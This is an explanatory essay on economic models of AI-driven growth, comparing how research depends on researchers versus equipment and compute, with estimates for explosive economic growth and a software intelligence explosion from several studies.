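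The number of researchers had not suddenly changed, so a strictly labor-driven equation cannot explain the increase. The Kinect also did work that had previously taken expert labor, which suggests that a new instrument can sometimes replace researchers more easily than the economy-wide elasticity implies. But the Kinect was an unusually large improvement in one tool, and most research budgets pay for many tools.

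### When machines do all the work of production

A 50 percent gain is small compared with what full automation of production could bring. In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research alone might not.

At present, each additional machine adds less than the last unless there are more workers to use it. If machines can do all the work, including building more machines, that limit disappears. Output becomes

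Y = m·K

where m is the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. If people invest a share s of output and a fraction d of machines wears out each year, the stock of machines grows at the rate s·m − d. With m at 1, s at 25 percent and d at 5 percent, the economy grows by 20 percent a year without a single new idea. If better technology doubles m, growth rises to 45 percent.

If only research is automated, production still requires people, so output per person cannot grow faster than A for long. Trammell and Korinek calculate that long-run growth in A would rise from one-third to one-half of the workforce's growth rate. This is smaller than the earlier calculation's increase from 0.54 to 1.16 percent a year because they apply the estimate of β for TFP directly to labor-augmenting technology. Both calculations leave growth below what Americans are used to.

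Research could nonetheless speed up greatly for a time. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The speedup would fade if production didn't change, but it might last long enough for the virtual researchers to work out how to automate production.

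The specifications give very different results in the reverse case, where machines do all the work of production but people still do research. Suppose output and spending on research goods both grow by 20 percent a year, and the number of researchers grows by 1 percent.

| Specification | Growth of A per year |
|---|---|
| Labor-driven | 0.5% |
| Complements (ε = 0.75), goods share one-third | 0.5% in the long run |
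| Cobb-Douglas, goods share one-third | 3.3% |
| Lab-equipment | 7.0% |

Output growth would not stay at 20 percent, because new ideas raise m. If research depends only on people, m grows at a steady rate, and the growth rate of output rises with it but never becomes infinite. If research also uses goods, with an elasticity of substitution of 1 between the two, the stock of machines and the supply of research goods both grow at a rate roughly proportional to m. The growth rate of m is then proportional to m, so m becomes infinite in finite time. Even a small goods share has this effect if nothing else limits production. If goods and people are complements in research, the scarcity of human researchers prevents it.

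### Increasing returns and fixed resources

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reach a similar conclusion by adding up returns to scale. If AI can do all work, output can buy every input. One percent more of every production input yields 1 percent more output, and 1 percent more research input eventually raises TFP by another 0.32 percent, according to the estimate by Bloom and colleagues. Increasing all these inputs by 1 percent therefore eventually yields 1.32 percent more output, so each round of reinvestment adds more than the one before. Today output can buy capital but not people, so the direct gain from production inputs is only about 0.4 percent, and the total is below 1 percent.

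With a surplus of 0.32, growth still accelerates if fixed resources, meaning inputs that nobody can produce, such as land, account for less than 32 percent of output. But the 0.32 comes from the number of effective researchers, and using it here assumes that AI does both research and production. The next table shows how large the share of fixed resources can be under other assumptions, with an elasticity of 1 between research goods and labor.

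| Research before automation | AI does production only | AI does production and research |
|---|---|---|
| Labor-driven | 0% | 32% |
| Mixed, goods share 0.16 | 4.8% | 30% |
| Mixed, goods share one-third | 9% | 27% |
| Lab-equipment | 21% | 21% |

Trammell and Korinek put the actual share of natural resources below 5 percent, with no clear sign that it is rising. If AI does research too, this share is well below the limit under every specification. If people still do the research and goods make up only 16 percent of its inputs, the limit is about the same as the actual share, and growth might not keep accelerating.

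Output growth could still be fast. With a resource share of 5 percent, output grows 20 times as fast as TFP in the long run, so if TFP grew by 0.9 percent a year, output would grow by 18 percent a year. When capital's share is a third, the multiple is 1.5.

These calculations assume that the resource share stays constant as the economy expands. If other inputs cannot easily replace land and energy, the share of land and energy will rise, and growth will eventually depend on finding ways to use them more efficiently. That point may be far off. Sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it, and Erdil and Besiroglu note that only about 1.5 million of 100 million square kilometers of habitable land are built up. A hundredfold expansion would allow about 18 years of growth at 30 percent a year.

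Erdil and Besiroglu also show that rapid growth need not depend on new ideas. They estimate that enough computing to replace one worker would cost about $15,000. At that price, even with technology held constant, an economy that saves 20 percent of its output could grow by 30 percent a year, their threshold for "explosive" growth. The estimate leaves out robots. If robots brought the cost to $60,000 per worker, the same formula would require a saving rate of 53 percent. Overall, they consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work.

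### Broad automation or research?

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work. US labor productivity grew an average of 1.9 percent a year from 1988 to 2022. Epoch AI attributes only 0.4 percentage points of that, or about 20 percent, to research. More capital per worker accounted for about half. Epoch AI also estimates that output responds about five times as strongly to labor as to research, and that the economy spends 20 times as much on all labor as on research labor.

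Its other argument is that research is hard to automate. Epoch AI judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of the 14 tasks that a US occupational survey lists for medical scientists. The others include preparing tissue samples and operating electron microscopes. An AI system that could do everything a scientist does could therefore do most other jobs too.

Epoch AI expects that even after AI takes over research, it will speed up science mainly through other work, such as building the infrastructure for experiments. In the LessWrong discussion of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, one of its authors added that technological progress also depends on general infrastructure, tools and supporting labor. This is close to the lab-equipment view, in which broad automation itself produces more ideas.

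Trammell and Korinek suggest that research may also need information that only economic activity generates, such as what people learn while working. A growing economy would supply more of this information, and a large number of AI researchers in a stagnant economy might run short of it.

But the 20 percent figure understates the role of research, because some of the growth that Epoch AI attributes to capital results from better technology. Once capital has adjusted, TFP growth of 0.4 percent raises output per worker by 0.67 percent, or about 35 percent of the total.

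By Epoch AI's own ratios, research is also the better use of AI workers while they are scarce. If output responds a fifth as strongly to research as to other labor, but research labor costs only a twentieth as much, an extra dollar spent on research labor eventually adds two to four times as much output as one spent on other labor. This advantage shrinks as research expands. Epoch AI also points out that companies capture only part of the benefit of research, so they may put their AI workers elsewhere.

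*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, focuses on AI research, which may be among the first jobs that AI takes over because salaries are high, the work allows trial and error, and few regulations require a person to do it. The reply adds that Epoch AI leaves out the feedback from automating chip research. This is a strong objection, because research's past contribution reflects the slow growth of its inputs and does not limit what research could contribute if AI multiplied those inputs. The objection is weaker for medicine or materials science, where much of the work is physical.

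### When extra output does not reach the laboratory

All the gains to research from higher output depend on laboratories being able to turn money into useful equipment. Baruffaldi and Gaessler found that some of what laboratories need, such as specialized instruments and samples, takes years of researchers' own time to develop. If this were true of half of research goods, a 50 percent rise in output would at first raise the flow of ideas in the mixed case by 7 percent instead of 14.

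Ordinary equipment also takes time to build. Erdil and Besiroglu find that these delays would not prevent growth of 30 percent a year if the world could expand its physical capital at that rate. The closest precedent is China, which sustained growth of about 10 percent and briefly reached 15. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could help close the gap by speeding up construction.

Research budgets may also grow more slowly than output. If research spending rose by 0.5 percent for each 1 percent rise in output, the immediate gain in the lab-equipment case would fall from 50 to 22 percent, and the eventual gain in A from 24 to 9 percent.

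Public research funding can lag behind economic growth. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026), the 2026 budget of the main US agency for medical research buys 10.3 percent less research than its 2003 budget, although the US economy has grown by more than half since then. The president's 2026 request would have cut the agency's budget by 40.6 percent, but Congress raised it by 1 percent. Total US research spending has kept pace with output over the long run because companies have spent more, so the risk of funding falling behind is greatest in fields that rely on public money.

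Companies pay for research only if they expect to profit from it. In many growth models, each new product replaces an older one, so faster innovation gives inventors less time to recover their costs. Trammell and Korinek note that many of these models already use a lab-equipment equation and still do not predict explosive growth, because companies spend less on research when they expect their products to be replaced sooner. A richer economy offers each inventor a larger market, but if products last half as long, that market has to be about twice as large to justify the same research.

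## AI research itself, where the research good is computing power

AI research offers a test of the specifications within a single industry. A few companies do most of the leading work, and they spend heavily on one research good, computing power. If progress depends on the number of researchers, AI systems that can do research could speed it up greatly using the chips a company already owns, but if it depends on experiments, the company also needs more chips.

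### Three uses for the same chips

Training compute produces the models that a company releases. Experimental compute goes into trial runs, in which researchers change the data, model design or training method and measure the effect. Inference compute runs finished models, including those that write code and analyze results for the company's researchers.

Experimental compute is the research good, R, and the inference compute that runs AI researchers supplies research labor, S. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but it does not necessarily let those researchers run more experiments.

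Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. An AI system uses roughly 500,000 tokens to do a day's worth of research. If AI reached the level of expert researchers at today's running costs, those chips could do the work of about 20 million people, give or take a factor of ten, whereas leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers.

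Most research compute now goes into experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found the same pattern at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai.

*Research acceleration* (2026) reported that OpenAI's coding agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday by mid-August. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record that month. But OpenAI's supply of compute had also grown, so the record could be due to the agents, the added compute or both.

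Another episode suggests that a shortage of chips was limiting experiments. In August, new security rules limited where OpenAI could run its Astra model, and the computing capacity for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in a week. Work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity.

### Computer vision before the large language models

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson made an early estimate for AI research in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022). They used 136 results published between 2012 and 2021 on two standard tests, classifying images and locating objects in them. They compared each result's improvement over earlier models with the compute used and the skill of the research team. To measure skill, they trained a neural network on about 49,000 papers to predict citations and journal quality from the authors' track records.

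For the two tests combined, 1 percent more compute went with 0.15 to 0.18 percent faster progress, and 1 percent more skill with 0.28 to 0.30 percent. A team that divided its budget efficiently would therefore spend a little over a third of it on compute. Estimates of this share from the separate tests range from 29 to 44 percent. In US universities, by comparison, equipment accounts for about 15 percent of research spending in physics and 14 percent in chemistry.

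Besiroglu and colleagues also estimated an elasticity of substitution close to 1 between compute and skill. However, they used an approximation that is accurate only near 1, so their estimate could easily be wrong if the true elasticity is far from 1.

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* predicts that the economic feedback loop would raise US productivity growth from its long-run average of 1.2 percent a year to between 2.1 and 2.4 percent if all research came to rely on capital as much as computer vision does.

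Raising capital's share of research costs from 10 to 36 percent more than doubles long-run growth in the model, but much of that increase depends on an assumption about returns to scale. The forecast raises the exponent on capital without lowering the one on labor, so doubling both inputs produces a larger increase in ideas than before. If the exponent on labor fell by as much as the one on capital rose, growth would increase by only about a third.

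The data also include only the compute used for each published model and omit earlier trial runs. Larger models often perform better without any new idea, so some of the apparent return to research compute may come from size alone.

### The same budgets, two elasticities

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. A company that minimizes its costs buys more compute per researcher when researchers become more expensive relative to compute. The size of this response gives the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers.

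Whitfill and Wu's main estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is 2.58, which makes the two good substitutes. But AI models have grown much larger, and useful experiments may have to grow with them. They therefore tried a second measure of the research good, the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the lowest elasticity the model allows. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

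The same set of budgets can support both answers. Suppose wages stay constant, the price of compute halves, and a company doubles its spending on compute per researcher. Suppose also that its largest model now needs eight times as much compute as before.

| | Compute | Experiments at the size of the largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Halves | Rises 4-fold |
| Quantity per researcher | Rises 4-fold | Halves |
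| Spending per researcher | Doubles | Doubles |
| Elasticity of substitution | 2 | 0.5 |

The company's accounts are the same in both columns. In the first, the company buys much more of something that has become cheaper, as it would with a substitute. In the second, something it cannot easily do without has become more expensive, so it spends more on it.

The choice between these measures greatly changes the estimated effect of adding researchers. Suppose the number of researchers rises a thousandfold while experimental compute stays the same, and compute initially accounts for two-thirds of research costs. Research input then rises about 170-fold if the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is 2.58, and tenfold if it is 1. It does not rise at all if the elasticity is zero.

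Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with other samples and methods:

| Data | ε with compute | ε with experiments near the largest models' size |
|---|---|---|
| All four companies, 2014–2024 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as similar in every case, but 0.89 is below 1, and 1.49 is not clearly different from 1. So the evidence that compute and researchers are good substitutes is weaker than the main estimate suggests.

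The estimate near zero has a different weakness. Companies rarely disclose experimental compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments each company can run, so the data contain no variation in that number, even though they are meant to measure its effect. A constant error in the ratio would not matter, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

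The headcounts are rough too, since they include staff outside research. Many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. The study has only 27 yearly observations, too few to determine which measure is right, but it shows that an elasticity is hard to interpret without first deciding what counts as an experiment.

### When AI research accelerates by itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in chips or human labor, a condition they call self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, A is the efficiency of AI software. Doubling A halves the compute a company needs to train an AI system to a given level of ability.

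More efficient software leads to more capable models, which contribute more to research, which makes the software more efficient still. Progress accelerates if the product of three elasticities is greater than 1:

(return to research) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort. With λ at 1, it equals 1/β. Experimental compute enters here, because Cunningham and colleagues measure the growth of research effort as an average over researchers, experimental compute and inference compute, weighted by the share of spending on each. They collected what information exists about these shares:

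| Input | Evidence on spending | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | About one-third of the cost of developing a model | 2 to 3 times a year |
| Experimental compute | About 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 | About 3.3 times a year for AI chips in general |
| Inference compute for research | No figure for its share of spending | Share of OpenAI's research compute rose 100-fold in six months |

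These figures describe different totals, so they do not add up to a complete budget. Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses. But researchers, chips and software efficiency have all roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1. With that value, the spending shares hardly affect this term.

They measure capability with an index that combines scores on many AI tests. In past data, a 1 percent increase in training compute is associated with a rise of about 0.065 points in the index, and they assume that a 1 percent gain in software efficiency has the same effect. Each extra point must therefore raise research effort by about 15 percent for the loop to sustain itself, since 0.065 × 15 is about 1.

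Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9 percent per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's answers are probably too high. A broader survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply only 2 to 4 percent per point.

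However, there could be a recent acceleration that the average doesn't show. If the last doubling of productivity took only five points, the current figure would already be 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues expect that newer models add more to research per point than older ones did. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March.

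Accounting for experimental compute lowers the estimate. The 9 percent figure treats a fourfold gain in researchers' productivity as a fourfold gain in research effort, which is true only in the labor-driven specification. If experiments instead account for two-thirds of research input and the elasticity of substitution is 1, research effort rises by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, and the estimate falls to 3 percent per point.

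### Full automation on a fixed stock of chips

The specifications differ even more once AI can do all the work of researchers. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, use figures for a leading company whose staff grew by 85 percent a year, research compute by 130 percent and software efficiency by 110 percent, all continuously compounded. For each specification, the β that fits this history is the growth rate of its research input divided by 110 percent.

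The next table covers the case where the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to software efficiency while the supply of experimental compute is fixed. Progress accelerates if the feedback exceeds 1.

| Specification | β that fits the history | Labor's share of research input | Feedback (labor's share ÷ β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-driven | 0.77 | 1 | 1.29 |
| Mixed, compute share two-thirds | 1.05 | 1/3 | 0.32 |
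| Lab-equipment, with compute as the good | 1.18 | 0 | 0 |

Progress accelerates only in the labor-driven case. The mixed specification assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between experiments and researchers, so it is more optimistic than a specification that treats them as complements. Correcting for complementarity would also apply to the network model described earlier, in which fully automated software research contributes exactly 1 to the total feedback.

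Estimates that count researchers as the only input can imply very rapid change. Chan and colleagues use such estimates for three areas of AI research to calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. Each doubling of software efficiency would take only 76 percent as long as the last. They leave out limits on compute and acknowledge that the data come from years when compute was also growing rapidly. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may therefore have come from more chips.

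### Doing more tasks and doing them more cheaply

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli, treats AI research as a set of tasks, some of which only people can do. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work a unit of compute can do on those tasks. Tadepalli assumes that tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61.

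With a fixed number of chips and people, research can keep accelerating only if AI efficiency and capability both improve enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do eventually limit the pace of research. Improving capability alone lets AI do more tasks, but the company has to spread the same chips over them, so its supply of AI labor does not grow.

For each kind of progress, Tadepalli calculates a return that has to exceed 1. The return for efficiency is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research staff. These rates are 92 and 86 percent a year with continuous compounding, so the return is 1.07.

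Estimating the return for capability takes more steps. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures how long skilled people take to do tasks that AI completes with a 50 percent success rate. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of its growth to better software. He estimates from METR's set of tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the remaining human work. After allowing for bottlenecks between tasks, he estimates a return of 3.45.

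Both central estimates pass the test, but the inputs are uncertain. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of cases. He cautions that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of cases, and uncertainty about its growth rate mattered more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined.

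The paper also states that experimental compute "appears nowhere in the model". Compute supplies only labor, so the model is a detailed version of the labor-driven specification. If experiments made up two-thirds of research input and had grown as in the previous table, the central return for efficiency would fall from 1.07 to about 0.27, and even the top of its 95 percent range would fall from 2.52 to about 0.6. The 49 percent figure therefore depends on experiments never becoming scarce.

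### Can researchers manage with fewer chips?

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls a shortage of compute one of the strongest objections to rapid acceleration through software alone. One reply is that companies can test ideas on small models and predict how they would work on large ones. Chan and colleagues note that some of these predictions already work from very small experiments, and that more research could improve them.

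Whitfill and Wu use a multiplier to account for smaller experiments. If an experiment one-thousandth the size of the largest models is just as informative, a company can run 1,000 times as many. A constant multiplier gives only a one-time gain, so experiments have to keep shrinking for the gains to continue. Suppose β is 1, the stock of chips is fixed and extra researchers cannot replace experiments. For software efficiency to keep tripling every year, the number of informative experiments would also have to triple every year. After five years, each would have to use 1/243 as much compute as today.

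In an article for Epoch AI, Josephson says the central question is whether the most important improvements carry over from small models to large ones. Some evidence suggests they do not. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Gundlach and others that found better software made training 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models but only 1.5 times as efficient for small ones. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high levels of compute and fairly small ones at low levels, so a company that ran only small experiments might have underrated it.

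Another reply is that AI could choose better experiments. In tests that Anthropic reported, its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for the company's 2025 models. As with other research goods, better judgment would count as an increase in R only if no number of people could match it. Tadepalli's model leaves out a possible acceleration from such judgment.

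More efficient software can also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, but it makes training large models more efficient by the same proportion. If experiments have to keep pace with those models, a company can still run only as many as before. If they do not, the savings on experiments also contributed to past progress, and the β that fits the historical data is higher. With a compute share of two-thirds, a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds two-thirds of a percent to research input, but β also rises by two-thirds. The two effects cancel, so progress slows as quickly as in the mixed case above.

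The most reliable solution is to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this in a larger version of their model, in which better AI raises a company's revenue and the revenue pays for more experimental and inference compute. The acceleration then depends on money, chip factories and electricity as well as software, much as the lab-equipment specification implies. Local opposition can also slow it down, and it stopped at least 20 US data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

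Companies could measure how far compute limits their research by randomly varying the labor and compute each research team gets. Such a trial would be cheaper with AI labor than with human labor. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both.

The answers would distinguish the specifications. With λ at 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress in the labor-driven case. In the mixed case with a compute share of two-thirds, doubling researchers makes progress 1.26 times as fast, while doubling compute makes it 1.59 times as fast. If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is near zero, doubling only one of them speeds up progress very little.

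### Fields with physical equipment

The problem of defining an experiment applies equally to other sciences. Now that DNA sequencing is cheap, for example, genetics laboratories do far more of it per scientist. But the number of studies per scientist may not have risen if a publishable study also needs far more sequencing than it used to. Counting the amount of sequencing could therefore make it look like a better substitute for labor than it is. The economy-wide elasticity of about 0.76 is based on the value of research capital and does not account for how large an experiment has to be.

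Judged by budgets alone, physical fields have more to gain from AI researchers than AI research does. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between researchers and equipment is 1, and equipment is held fixed. A thousandfold increase in researchers then raises research input about 350-fold in a physical field with an equipment share of 15 percent, but only tenfold in AI research with a share of two-thirds. If the elasticity is 0.5, research input can't rise above 6.7 times its old level in the physical field or 1.5 times in AI research, however many researchers are added.

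But equipment budgets understate how much research depends on things other than people. The university figures cover equipment and software but not chemicals or laboratory animals, and scientists also use large facilities their departments do not pay for. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a study of Diamond Light Source, a British facility that produces intense X-rays. After it opened, scientists nearby published more than those elsewhere in the country.

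The elasticity may also be lower in physical fields, because shortages of other research inputs are harder to work around than shortages of compute. An AI company can move chips from running AI researchers to running experiments, but a hospital cannot fill a clinical trial by reassigning its scientists. A small trial may also miss a rare side effect that a large one would reveal. Chan and colleagues note that progress in biology may depend on slower, costlier and less precise feedback from the real world. A large AI training run can also take three months or more, but many AI experiments are much shorter.

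Faster AI research would help these fields if it produced AI systems that are better at biology or chemistry, but Cunningham and colleagues warn that it might not. AI could become much better at tasks with quick, clear results, such as making software more efficient, while improving slowly at work that needs other kinds of data. AI research could then accelerate while medical laboratories gained little, even if they had plenty of equipment.
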